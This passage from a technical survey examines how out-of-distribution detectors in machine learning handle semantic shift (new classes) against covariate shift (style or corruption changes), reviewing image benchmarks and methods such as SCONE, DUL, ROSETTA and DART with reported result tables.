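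The two figures are not directly comparable, because half of the full test set is malicious but less than 1% of the new-family set is. In a related test, the detector caught 94% of malware while flagging 1% of harmless files. At those rates, 99% of its alarms on the full set would be correct. On the new-family set, only 46% would be correct, even if the detector caught new families as often as known ones. The new-family set contains 2,709 malicious files. Repeating the test with the same number of malicious files from known families would show how much of the drop comes from novelty.

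## Image benchmarks that try to measure each shift alone

The two shifts are easier to separate in images than in malware, because people agree on the names of most everyday objects, while malware analysts often decide which programs belong to a family only after the programs arrive. Image researchers can also choose test images so that, as far as possible, only the class or only the appearance changes.

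### Attributes that fix the label

The two-axis view in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives the split its best foundation. The paper describes each image by its attributes, such as colour, texture or the shape of a bird's beak. A hidden variable z generates both the attributes and the pixels. The class label is a function of some attributes, which the paper calls semantic (Y_S). The other attributes are covariate (Y_C) and can vary freely without changing the label. Each shift then has its own definition:

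semantic shift: P_test(Y_S) ≠ P_train(Y_S)

covariate shift: P_test(Y_C) ≠ P_train(Y_C)

The paper's example is a perception system that has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is a semantic shift and nightfall is a covariate shift. A bicycle at night is both, which these definitions allow, unlike those of Tamang and colleagues. Dividing the attributes this way also has a practical basis, since a classifier is trained to tell the semantic attributes apart and ignore the rest. It should therefore react differently when each kind changes.

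The label set still determines which attributes are semantic. Colour is a covariate attribute for a vehicle classifier but a semantic one for a traffic-light classifier. Because the same z generates both kinds of attribute, they can also be correlated. Camels mostly appear on sand, so a new class of camels would also introduce new backgrounds. The axes can therefore be distinct by definition but hard to separate in data. The paper acknowledges that no framing is "uniquely optimal".

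### Removing everything but the new class

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) tried to break this correlation with a test set in which only the class changes. Many image classifiers learn from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers have often tested detectors on images from other collections, such as iNaturalist (wild species) or Textures (surface patterns). A detector can do well on these by reacting to the style of the collection.

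The new test set comes from ImageNet-21K, which contains ImageNet-1K. The same process produced both collections, and both take their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific. The researchers removed four groups of classes.

| Removed from ImageNet-21K | Example of the problem |
|---|---|
| The known classes and everything above or below them in WordNet | "Frozen dessert" includes ice cream, a known class |
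| All organisms | "Herbivore" contains images of cattle, but WordNet does not link the two |
| Classes that a broader reading of the known ones would cover | A classifier of dogs and vehicles may have learned "animal", which covers cats |
| Classes that look like known ones | A viola looks like a violin |

The last step took 20 hours of looking through images by hand, and a final review for mislabelled images took another six. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

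The cat is difficult to place in the two-axis view because it is a new class if the known class is "dog", but a covariate shift if the classifier has in effect learned "animal". Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky accept that the definition is ambiguous here. They broadened the known classes to the most general categories that still kept them distinct, then removed everything those categories cover. This makes their measurements cleaner but excludes the cases in which the two shifts are hard to distinguish, much as the CADE evaluation left out the malware family Opfake. Their set also contains no animals or plants, while ImageNet-1K has many, so the subject matter still differs.

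A test on untrained networks suggests that few low-level differences remain between ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD. The researchers ran detectors on five networks with random weights. Because these networks had learned no classes, the detectors should have done no better than chance, and this was the result on ImageNet-OOD. But the detectors flagged blurred ImageNet photographs as unusual and rated noisy ones as more ordinary than the originals. Detectors can therefore respond to covariate shift before a network has learned anything.

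### Drawings of known things against photographs of new ones

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky then compared how trained detectors responded to ImageNet-OOD and to ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They measured how far each image lay from the nearest ImageNet-1K photograph, using features from a separate network trained without labels. At similar distances, newer detectors such as the energy score flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD.

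In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich lowered the classifier's confidence only slightly, from about 100% to 98%. The original photograph ranked as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images on the energy score, but the zoomed version ranked as more familiar than only 83.7%. The zoomed version ranked as more familiar than 61.6% of them on ViM, a detector that combines a network's features and outputs.

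The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over 13 networks. The middle two columns use ordinary ImageNet photographs as the ID images, and the last column uses ImageNet-R.

| Detector | New classes from another collection | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, with ImageNet-R as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
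| Energy score | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

ASH-B beats the softmax score, which uses only the highest class probability, by 5.5 points on the other collection, but no detector beats the softmax score by more than 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD. Much of the apparent progress in finding new classes therefore seems to come from covariate shift in the test images. Every figure in the last column is below 50%, so a detector usually scores a drawing of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown one.

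Separate experiments in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gave similar results. Replacing the softmax score with the energy score raised AUROC for detecting ImageNet-R from 80.53% to 87.04%. On new classes from ImageNet-21K, AUROC fell slightly, from 80.16% to 79.76% on an easy set and from 75.01% to 74.96% on a hard one.

### Full-spectrum detection

Full-spectrum detection counts images like those in ImageNet-R as in-distribution. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) introduced the idea along with three benchmarks.

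| Benchmark | Training images | Shifted images to accept | Images to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Postal digits, house numbers | Letters, clothes, textures, objects, scenes |
| OBJECTS | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes | Other objects, clean and corrupted, plus digits, clothes and textures |
| COVID | Chest X-rays from the Valencia region | Chest X-rays from two other sources | Bone X-rays, CT scans, digits, objects, textures |

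In DIGITS, the softmax score's AUROC for letters was 88.77% when only MNIST digits counted as ID, and 32.54% when the shifted digits were included. The energy score's AUROC fell from 99.67% to 25.49%. An AUROC against a mixed group is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, weighted by their size. Of the 45,330 test digits, 10,000 (22%) are from MNIST. If the researchers pooled them all, the energy score's AUROC against the shifted digits alone was about 4.5%, since 0.22 × 99.67 + 0.78 × 4.5 is roughly 25.5. That would mean the detector almost always rated a house number or postal digit as stranger than a letter. A full-spectrum score therefore depends heavily on how many shifted images the researchers include.

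Yang, Zhou and Liu also built a detector that uses only style, measured by the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer. These statistics carry little information about what an image shows. With only MNIST digits as ID, the detector reached 99.79% on letters and more than 99.9% on the other five collections, so a detector could pass the older test without recognising digits.

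The proposed method, SEM, subtracts this style score from a score based on the network's final features. The subtraction is valid if class and style features are independent. SEM reached 96.74% on letters with the shifted digits included. In the older test, it scored only 77.26% on textures, compared with 99.34% for the softmax score, presumably because SEM had removed style, which was the best clue.

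OBJECTS tests both shifts together by including the new classes from CIFAR-100 in clean and corrupted form. Corruption raised the softmax score's AUROC for these classes from 70.17% to 74.12%, but lowered the Mahalanobis score's from 72.05% to 68.13%. The effect of covariate shift on detecting new classes therefore depends on the detector.

The COVID results are harder to interpret. The softmax score's AUROC for CT scans was 11.31%, but Yang, Zhou and Liu do not report the AUROC without the shifted X-rays. All 375 shifted X-rays show patients with COVID-19, so the change of source coincides with the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found the same kind of confounding in chest X-ray datasets.

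### Scores in 2026

Newer detectors still lose much of their accuracy when the ID data include covariate-shifted images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) and *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) report ImageNet results with and without these images. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over five collections of new classes. The last two rows are from Dai and colleagues.

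| Detector | Network | Standard | Full-spectrum | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | ResNet-50 | 81.55 | 67.71 | 13.84 |
| Energy score | ResNet-50 | 84.03 | 66.67 | 17.36 |
| KNN | ResNet-50 | 82.55 | 66.34 | 16.21 |
| GradNorm | ResNet-50 | 83.34 | 75.17 | 8.17 |
| ASH-S | ResNet-50 | 89.68 | 76.25 | 13.43 |
| Energy score | DINOv2 | 80.57 | 66.54 | 14.03 |
| OCO | DINOv2 | 87.75 | 77.40 | 10.35 |

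Dai and colleagues propose OCO, a detector that checks whether the combination of objects in an image also occurred in training. It has the best average in their comparison but reaches only 58.25% on SSB-hard, a collection of 980 new classes similar to the known ones. Eight of the ten detectors they tested on DINOv2 fell below 50% on SSB-hard. The energy score's small lead over the softmax score on ResNet-50 disappears under full-spectrum conditions.

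GradNorm's score drops the least, but its average depends on which collections are used. In the full-spectrum test, it scored 87.62% on iNaturalist and 85.99% on Textures, the kind of specialised collections that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky warn about. It scored only 61.33% on SSB-hard.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept covariate-shifted images. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows the full-spectrum convention, which accepts them. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treat ImageNet-R as data to flag. The same behaviour can therefore count as success or failure. Because the energy score tends to flag drawings, it scored 87.04% when drawings were the target and 38.9% when drawings counted as in-distribution and new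 classes were the target.

Flagging covariate-shifted images of known classes can be justified because the classifier may mislabel them. In a 200-class experiment by Dai and colleagues, a standard classifier labelled only 44.84% of ImageNet-R images correctly. Full-spectrum detection requires the detector to accept the misclassified 55% too, which is one reason some researchers prefer to score detectors on how well they catch the classifier's mistakes.

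### Degrees of novelty

All these benchmarks treat a class as either known or new. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that novelty is a matter of degree. They compare it to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Likewise, an image has no exact point at which it becomes different enough from the training data to be OOD. Their examples include "African bush elephant", which can count as a new class even though "African elephant" is already known.

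Some of their examples show poor labels more than vague boundaries. An African bush elephant is an African elephant, so the known label is correct. "Food" is a broader category that includes "corn", so both labels can be correct. A photograph labelled "athlete" may also show a T-shirt, a known class, because one label cannot describe everything in the picture. The boundary between malware families is a better example of vagueness.

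Even when the boundary is vague, some cases are clear, such as the difference between a gasket and an elephant. Long and colleagues don't deny this, but they want to measure how far each image has shifted instead of deciding which side of the boundary it falls on. An operator still has to choose a threshold for rejecting images, but researchers can see how a detector behaves on either side of that threshold.

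### Splitting CLIP features in two

To measure the two shifts separately, Long and colleagues use CLIP, a model that gives an image and a matching description similar features. They multiply an image's features f by a square matrix W and cut the result in half:

f_sem = first half of f · W

f_cov = second half of f · W

They train W on text alone, because it is easy to change one part of a sentence and leave the rest. For example, "a sketch of a dog" differs from "a photo of a dog" in style, and "a photo of a car" differs from it in class. With d for the cosine distance within one half, α for a fixed margin, and the three texts shortened to photo-dog, sketch-dog and photo-car, the losses are

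L_sem = d_sem(photo-dog, sketch-dog) − d_sem(photo-dog, photo-car) + α

L_cov = d_cov(photo-dog, photo-car) − d_cov(photo-dog, sketch-dog) + α

Suppose α is 0.2, and in the semantic half the sketch is 0.3 from the photo of the dog and the car is 0.4 from it. L_sem is then 0.1, and moving the sketch to 0.2 from the photo reduces the loss to zero. The first loss trains the semantic half to ignore style, and the second trains the covariate half to ignore class. A third term keeps W orthogonal, so it only rotates or reflects the features and loses no information.

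Long and colleagues then apply W to images. They measure an image's semantic shift as the distance from its semantic half to that of the tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K image, and its covariate shift in the same way with the other half. Using the tenth-nearest image instead of the nearest is meant to reduce noise. They divide each distance into eight levels, which sorts 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into 64 groups. They then use each group that is large enough to test as the OOD data, with ordinary ImageNet-1K test images as the ID data.

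### What raises and lowers the scores

A detector's sensitivity is the average change in its AUROC, in percentage points, for each extra level of shift. Long and colleagues report sensitivity without a sign, so the table adds a minus sign where AUROC falls as covariate shift grows. The last two columns are for Syn-IS, a set of generated images in 51 styles that Long and colleagues made because ImageNet-21K has little variety of style.

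| Detector | ImageNet-21K: semantic | Covariate | Syn-IS: semantic | Covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 6.64 | −2.18 | 3.30 | 1.71 |
| Softmax score | 5.59 | −1.95 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| Mahalanobis score | 3.50 | −1.98 | 2.71 | 2.91 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | −0.56 | 2.85 | −0.72 |

On ImageNet-21K, the softmax score gains about 39 points from the lowest to the highest level of the semantic axis and loses about 14 over the same range of the covariate axis. Long and colleagues conclude that semantic shift is the main influence on most detectors. GradNorm is an exception, and they suspect that it relies on low-level features that CLIP does not capture.

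On the generated images, covariate shift often has the opposite effect. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change of style makes the class harder to recognise, so a new class is harder to detect. An extreme style, such as cut paper, looks unfamiliar whatever class the image shows, and this raises the novelty score. Because every Syn-IS image counts as OOD, the higher score improves AUROC. If the image showed a known class, the same high score would be a false alarm.

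### Why the two studies disagree

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky conclude that detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift, whereas Long and colleagues conclude the reverse. Much of the disagreement comes from how widely image styles vary in each benchmark. ImageNet-21K photographs resemble ImageNet-1K photographs, so covariate shift can affect the scores only slightly. ImageNet-R has a wider range of styles, including paintings and cartoons. Styles also vary widely in Syn-IS, where the Mahalanobis score is more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift.

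A simplified example shows how both conclusions can hold for one detector. Suppose the detector computes an image's novelty score by adding its covariate shift to three times its semantic shift. Among photographs whose semantic shift ranges from 0 to 8 and whose covariate shift ranges from 0 to 3, semantic shift accounts for most of the differences in score. But a cartoon of a known class, with a semantic shift of 0 and a covariate shift of 20, scores 20, which is higher than the 17 for a photograph of a new class with a semantic shift of 5 and a covariate shift of 2.

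Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky test whether a detector confuses a drawing of a known class with a new class. Long and colleagues' main test can't show this confusion because they never count a covariate-shifted image as in-distribution.

One level of semantic shift is also not the same amount of change as one level of covariate shift, so sensitivities of 5.59 to semantic shift and 1.95 to covariate shift do not prove that class matters nearly three times as much as style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compare images at equal distances, but those distances depend on how much weight another network gives to style. Sensitivity measures how steeply AUROC rises as the shift grows, so a detector can have high sensitivity and low AUROC. KNN has the highest semantic sensitivity of the eight detectors that Long and colleagues tested, but the lowest AUROC of the nine tested on ImageNet-OOD.

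The results of Long and colleagues are the better guide for an operator who expects only photographs like those in ImageNet. The full-spectrum results are more relevant if drawings, sketches or badly corrupted images of known classes may also arrive.

### Whether CLIP separates class from style

Any orthogonal matrix produces two halves, so having f_sem and f_cov is not evidence that class and style are separable. Long and colleagues tested the halves by using each one to classify images without further training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions.

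| Features | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of CLIP | 70.11 | 44.39 | 64.82 |
| Semantic half | 67.49 | 43.06 | 66.81 |
| Covariate half | 7.31 | 2.62 | 0.81 |

The separation is good but incomplete. The semantic half keeps nearly all the class information, and it does better than the full features on ImageNet-R, which suggests that it has lost some style information. The covariate half is correct only 7.31% of the time, still 73 times the rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

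These tests measure how much class information each half contains, but not how much style remains in the semantic half. The ImageNet-C results give some reason to doubt that the semantic half is free of style, because corruption lowers its accuracy by 24 points, almost as much as it lowers that of the full features. The corrupted photographs show the same objects, but their semantic features move enough to change many predictions, so a corrupted photograph may register as a semantic shift. This is not necessarily a fault in W, because blur can destroy the details that identify an object, and no rotation of the features can restore them.

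The group sizes raise the same doubt. Of the 43,793 images at the highest covariate level, 88% are also at the highest semantic level, compared with 7% of all images. None are at the lowest semantic level. Long and colleagues attribute this to a correlation within ImageNet-21K, which is plausible because unusual things may tend to appear in unusual kinds of picture. But imperfect separation of the two shifts would produce the same pattern, because an unusual style would then increase both distances.

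The empty groups probably affect the sensitivities too. At high covariate levels, the average includes mostly images with a large semantic shift, which are easier to detect, and this partly hides the harm from covariate shift. The averages at low semantic levels leave out the images with the most covariate shift, which are harder to detect, so the effect of semantic shift may also be larger than it looks.

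Syn-IS removes the imbalance by having 5,000 images in every group. But Long and colleagues used CLIP to assign its levels as well, so it can't test whether CLIP separates the shifts correctly. They also found that GradNorm did much worse on Syn-IS, perhaps because each generated image tends to show one object, while many ImageNet-21K photographs show several. The number of objects is neither class nor style, so the two axes may not cover everything detectors respond to.

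ImageNet-R would allow a more direct test of the decomposition, because people have already labeled its images by class and style. If the decomposition works, a cartoon of a dog should be no further from the training images than a photograph of a dog is when only the semantic half is compared. A classifier given only the semantic half should also be unable to tell cartoons from paintings.

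## Methods for data in which both shifts are mixed

Benchmark images come sorted into known and new classes, but a deployed model receives both in one unlabelled stream. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, use that stream as extra training data. Their method, SCONE, trains one network to classify known classes under covariate shift and to reject new ones. They describe the stream as a mixture:

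P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) · P_in + π_c · P_cov + π_s · P_sem

Here P_in is the distribution of ordinary inputs from known classes, P_cov is the distribution of inputs from known classes after covariate shift, and P_sem is the distribution of inputs from new classes. The operator does not know the shares π_c and π_s, or which group any input belongs to.

The mixture has no separate term for inputs with both shifts. An image of a new class of sign in fog would fall under P_sem, but the new-class images in the main experiments were all uncorrupted. The results therefore cover both shifts in the same deployment, but not in the same image.

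### The energy margin

SCONE decides whether to reject an input by its energy,

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

where f_k(x) is the network's raw score for class k. Raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 give an energy of about −6.0, while three scores of −2 give +0.9. The detector rejects any input with an energy above zero. Training then solves this problem:

minimise the share of unlabelled inputs with E(x) ≤ 0

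subject to: at most a share α of labelled inputs have E(x) ≥ η

and: the classifier mislabels at most a share τ of labelled inputs

The first line maximizes the share of the stream that the detector rejects. The second limits this by requiring low energy for the labelled training images, with α set to 5%. Ordinary images in the stream look like the labelled ones, so the detector can't reject many of them without breaking this limit. The third line protects accuracy on the known classes. In practice, the researchers replace these shares with smooth approximations that a network can be trained on.

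Setting η to zero gives WOODS, an earlier method for streams without covariate shift. If the stream contains noisy images of known classes, WOODS tends to reject them too, because rejecting them also reduces the quantity in the first line. Training raises the energy of these images by lowering their raw scores, including the score of the correct class, so the classifier makes more mistakes on them.

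SCONE avoids this by making η negative, for example −10. Labelled images must then have energies far below the rejection boundary. A noisy photograph of a dog has features similar to those of a clean one, so its energy falls too.

Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes. They assume that every covariate-shifted input lies within a distance δ of a training input of the same class in feature space, and that the difference between the two raw scores changes by at most L per unit of distance. If every training input meets the constraints, the network accepts and correctly labels every covariate-shifted input when

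η < −log 2 − Lδ/2

With L = 2 and δ = 3, the margin has to be below about −3.7.

The proof that the detector accepts an input uses only the input's distance from the training data, so the detector would also accept inputs from a new class within the same distance. The margin can separate the two shifts only if covariate-shifted inputs lie closer to the training data than new classes do. This is plausible for slightly noisy photographs, but less so for drawings, which many detectors score as more anomalous than photographs of new classes.

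### SCONE against methods built for one goal

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 as the known classes. Half of the unlabelled stream was CIFAR-10 images with added noise, and a tenth was photographs of house numbers. The table gives accuracy on the noisy images and FPR@95, which here is the share of house-number photographs that the detector accepts.

| Method | Main goal | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR@95 |
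|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, energy score | Neither | 75.05% | 35.59% |
| Ordinary training, Mahalanobis score | Detection | 75.05% | 12.89% |
| Mixup | Generalisation | 79.17% | 97.33% |
| IRM | Generalisation | 77.92% | 63.65% |
| Outlier exposure | Detection | 37.61% | 0.84% |
| WOODS | Detection | 52.76% | 2.11% |
| SCONE | Both | 84.69% | 10.86% |

SCONE labelled noisy images more accurately than Mixup and IRM, which were designed for that purpose. However, Mixup and IRM did not use the unlabelled stream, which contained the same kind of noise as the test. Outlier exposure and WOODS did use the stream, and they detected new classes much better than SCONE but lost a great deal of accuracy. SCONE had also trained on unlabelled house numbers before it was tested on detecting them, so the experiment does not show how it would handle a new class that first appears after training.

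SCONE reduces the trade-off without removing it. Changing the margin from 0 to −10 raised accuracy on noisy images by 32 points, but also raised FPR@95 from 2.11% to 10.86%. A margin of −20 didn't improve accuracy further and raised FPR@95 to 19.04%. On 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE labelled 65.34% of noisy images correctly but accepted 27.13% of new-class images. The corresponding figures for WOODS were 44.46% and 10.50%.

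An operator has to choose the margin without labels. Bai and colleagues suggest measuring what share of a separate unlabelled sample the detector rejects at different margins, and choosing the margin at which that share drops. With margins between 0 and −2, the detector rejected 56–58% of the sample, close to the 60% that had undergone one shift or the other. At −10 it rejected only 17%, much closer to the 10% from new classes. The drop is easy to see in this experiment, but it might not appear in a stream with several kinds of noise or with new classes that resemble known ones.

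The share of images rejected also provides information missing from the accuracy figures, which count a correctly labelled image as a success even if the detector rejects it. Half the sample was noisy, so a detector that rejected 17% of the whole sample rejected at most 35% of the noisy images.

### The argument that detection harms generalisation

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue that many leading detectors owe their success to a hidden loss of accuracy under covariate shift. They call this the sensitive-robust dilemma. Training a model to be uncertain about new classes also makes it uncertain about noisy images of known classes.

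Their theorem concerns detectors that use the highest class probability. In slightly simplified form, it is

error under covariate shift ≥ C − √(2(L − log K)) − 2d

The error is the usual classification loss, K is the number of classes, and C is a constant that depends on the data and the type of model. L is the detection loss on new-class inputs. It reaches its minimum, log K, when the model gives every known class the same probability. With ten classes, log K is about 2.3. Lowering L from 2.8 to 2.3 reduces the square root from 1 to 0, which raises the lowest possible classification error by 1.

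The term d measures how far apart covariate-shifted inputs and new-class inputs are. Two models of the same type may differ more in their predictions on one group than on the other, and d is the largest such gap over all pairs of models. If d is small, no model of this type can be uncertain about new classes without also being uncertain about noisy images of known ones. If d is large, the bound may be too low to matter.

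Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that d is small, because new classes are so diverse that some will resemble covariate-shifted inputs. But a few similar inputs don't make the two distributions close. If the networks are flexible enough to tell noisy CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, two of them can agree on the house numbers and disagree on the noisy images, which makes d close to its maximum of 1. The theorem is therefore most informative when the two groups are hard to tell apart.

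A second argument applies to detectors trained to give new classes high energy. This training lowers each raw score in proportion to the probability of its class. For an input with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, about 94% of the total reduction falls on the highest score. This brings the scores closer together and makes the model less certain, as training on class probabilities also does.

The measured conflict is large on CIFAR-10 but almost absent on a 200-class version of ImageNet. Every method in the table except ordinary training also used an auxiliary training set of images from other classes. FPR@95 is again the share of new-class images accepted.

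| Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy on noisy images | FPR@95 | ImageNet-200: accuracy on noisy images | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax score | 87.35% | 41.96% | 74.84% | 58.23% |
| High entropy on new classes | 72.57% | 6.63% | 74.75% | 53.62% |
| High energy on new classes | 79.03% | 3.61% | 73.31% | 59.73% |
| WOODS | 80.14% | 7.12% | 74.98% | 51.71% |
| SCONE | 78.80% | 7.02% | 74.91% | 52.52% |
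| DUL | 88.01% | 5.89% | 75.59% | 49.14% |

On noisy CIFAR-10 images, SCONE did worse than ordinary training in Zhang and colleagues' tests, whereas Bai and colleagues found a gain of almost 10 points. Zhang and colleagues mention only images of new classes as auxiliary data, so SCONE may have lacked the unlabelled noisy images it was designed to use.

The results also depended on the weight of the detection loss. With the energy loss, the largest weight cut FPR@95 from 20.57% to 6.11% but raised the error on noisy images from 9.55% to 24.38%. The smallest weight cut FPR@95 to 14.69% without increasing the error.

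### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues propose decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL) as a remedy. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is, instead of a single set. The distribution has one positive parameter per class, and dividing each parameter by their total gives the predicted probabilities.

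Suppose a model assigns a number to each of three classes. The numbers 90, 5 and 5 give probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and so do 18, 1 and 1. The overall uncertainty, which is the uncertainty of these final class probabilities, is the same in both cases. But the second set of numbers gives a more spread-out distribution over possible class probabilities. This spread is the distributional uncertainty, which is meant to be high for inputs unlike the training data. A detector can therefore flag the second input without making the classifier less sure of its label.

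DUL starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it with the loss

classification loss + λ · max(0, h₀ + m − h) + γ · KL(p, p₀)

The last two terms apply to the auxiliary new-class images. Here h₀ and h are the distributional uncertainty before and after fine-tuning, and m is the required increase. The loss rewards higher distributional uncertainty, while the KL term penalises movement of the class probabilities p away from their original values p₀.

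In the table, DUL matches or beats ordinary training on noisy images and detects new classes much better on CIFAR-10. It needs auxiliary images of other classes, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They measure detection only against clean images of known classes, so the results do not show how many noisy images DUL would reject.

The conflict comes largely from losses that use the same quantity for classification and for detecting new classes. If low confidence is the only sign of a new class, training a model to detect new classes also makes it less confident in its own predictions. Adding DUL's last term to energy training raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 79.03% to 87.45%, while FPR@95 rose only from 3.61% to 6.17%. Adding it to entropy training also restored accuracy, but FPR@95 rose from 6.63% to 29.56% because entropy training raises the same uncertainty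 that the added term suppresses. Zhang and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly cover detectors with a separate output for novelty.

Some conflict between accepting known objects under covariate shift and rejecting new ones remains whatever loss function is used. If heavy blur makes a known object and a new one look the same, no detector can accept one and reject the other.

### Why adapting during use can go wrong

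SCONE and DUL train the model before deployment, whereas test-time adaptation keeps updating it during use, usually by minimising the entropy of its predictions. The best-known method, Tent, does this by adjusting only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals.

*Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) describes itself as the first work on adapting to a stream that contains unknown classes. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that such classes distort the averages that the normalisation layers compute from each batch, and that minimising entropy on them makes the model's confidence useless for judging whether to trust the model.

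Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, give a geometric explanation for the loss of useful confidence. A class's raw score is the product of the length of the input's feature vector, the length of the class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. The weight vectors stay fixed during adaptation, so the model can become more confident either by turning the feature vector towards the right class's weight vector or by lengthening it. Zhao and colleagues found that entropy minimisation mainly lengthened the feature vectors, for both known and new classes.

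For example, raw scores of 2, 1.2 and 1 for an unknown cardboard box give a highest class probability of 55%. If adaptation doubles the length of the box's feature vector, the scores become 4, 2.4 and 2, and the probability rises to 75%, so the box looks more familiar even though the model has learned nothing about boxes.

Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, measured both effects on a stream of equal parts corrupted CIFAR-10 images and corrupted house numbers. Tent raised accuracy on the known classes from 81.74% to 85.26% but lowered the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 77.89% to 70.02%. Replacing the softmax with a separate probability for each class let all the probabilities be low at once. With this change, Tent's accuracy stayed almost the same, at 85.08%, and its AUROC rose to 83.01%.

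One solution is to update only on known classes, which requires a detector that works before the model has adapted. Zhao and colleagues tested how well entropy can sort corrupted images into known and new classes. Even with the best threshold, which can be found only with labels, entropy sorted 76% of images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 67% on ImageNet. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains that severe covariate shift can make a model uncertain about known classes while it is confident about some new ones.

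Sorting errors are especially harmful in UniEnt, a 2024 entropy optimisation method. UniEnt minimises prediction entropy on inputs it classifies as known and maximises it on the rest. A corrupted image of a dog that falls on the wrong side of the threshold therefore trains the model to be less confident about dogs.

### An open-set method with gentler updates

Zhao and colleagues' method, ROSETTA, still sorts the inputs but replaces entropy maximisation with two other loss terms. For inputs presumed to belong to known classes, an angular loss turns each feature vector towards its class average without lengthening it. For inputs presumed to belong to new classes, a norm loss shortens the feature vector, which lowers the raw scores. The table gives their results, with each method built on Tent.

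| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | AUROC | ImageNet: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.73% | 77.89% | 28.21% | 49.63% |
| Tent | 79.38% | 65.39% | 45.82% | 51.34% |
| UniEnt | 84.31% | 92.28% | 47.53% | 56.33% |
| ROSETTA | 84.34% | 93.75% | 48.01% | 57.35% |

All the images, known and new, are corrupted, so each new image has both shifts at once. ROSETTA is slightly better than UniEnt on every measure, and both are far better than Tent at detecting house numbers. On ImageNet, where the new classes resemble the known ones, adaptation greatly improves accuracy, but detection of the new classes stays close to chance.

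Tent lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this study, but Li and Shelhamer found that it raised accuracy. Accuracy without adaptation is almost identical in the two studies, so different update settings are a likely cause of the disagreement. Both studies found that Tent made detection worse.

The trade-off between accuracy and detection remains in ROSETTA. With the angular loss alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.66% and AUROC was 85.63%. Adding the norm loss raised AUROC to 93.75% but reduced accuracy to 84.34%. On real road scenes, ROSETTA improved on Tent's mIoU by 0.24 points in rain and 0.25 in snow. Zhao and colleagues report no detection score for those scenes.

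The share of new classes in the stream also affects accuracy. When Li and Shelhamer raised it from 25% to 75% on corrupted ImageNet images, UniEnt's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 32.4%, and Tent's fell from 7.2% to 4.0%, well below the unadapted model's 18.2%. Tent reached only 9.64% even without new classes, so they were not the only cause of its collapse. In this test the model kept adapting as one type of corruption followed another, so errors could build up.

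### Tracking known and new classes together

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave the network unchanged and adapt only the detector. They assume that known and new classes are affected by the same conditions at the same time, as when snow falls on both familiar and unfamiliar vehicles. Their method, DART, tracks two points in feature space, one for the known classes and one for the new, as both move with changing conditions.

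DART sorts the first batch by the softmax score. It picks the threshold with Otsu's method, which splits a set of numbers into two groups that are as distinct as possible. The average features of each group become the two starting points, or prototypes. In later batches, DART scores an input by

1 − d_known / (d_known + d_new)

where d_known and d_new are its distances from the two prototypes. An input at distances 3 and 9 scores 0.75. If fog doubles both distances, the score stays the same, which a fixed limit on the distance from the training data could not ensure.

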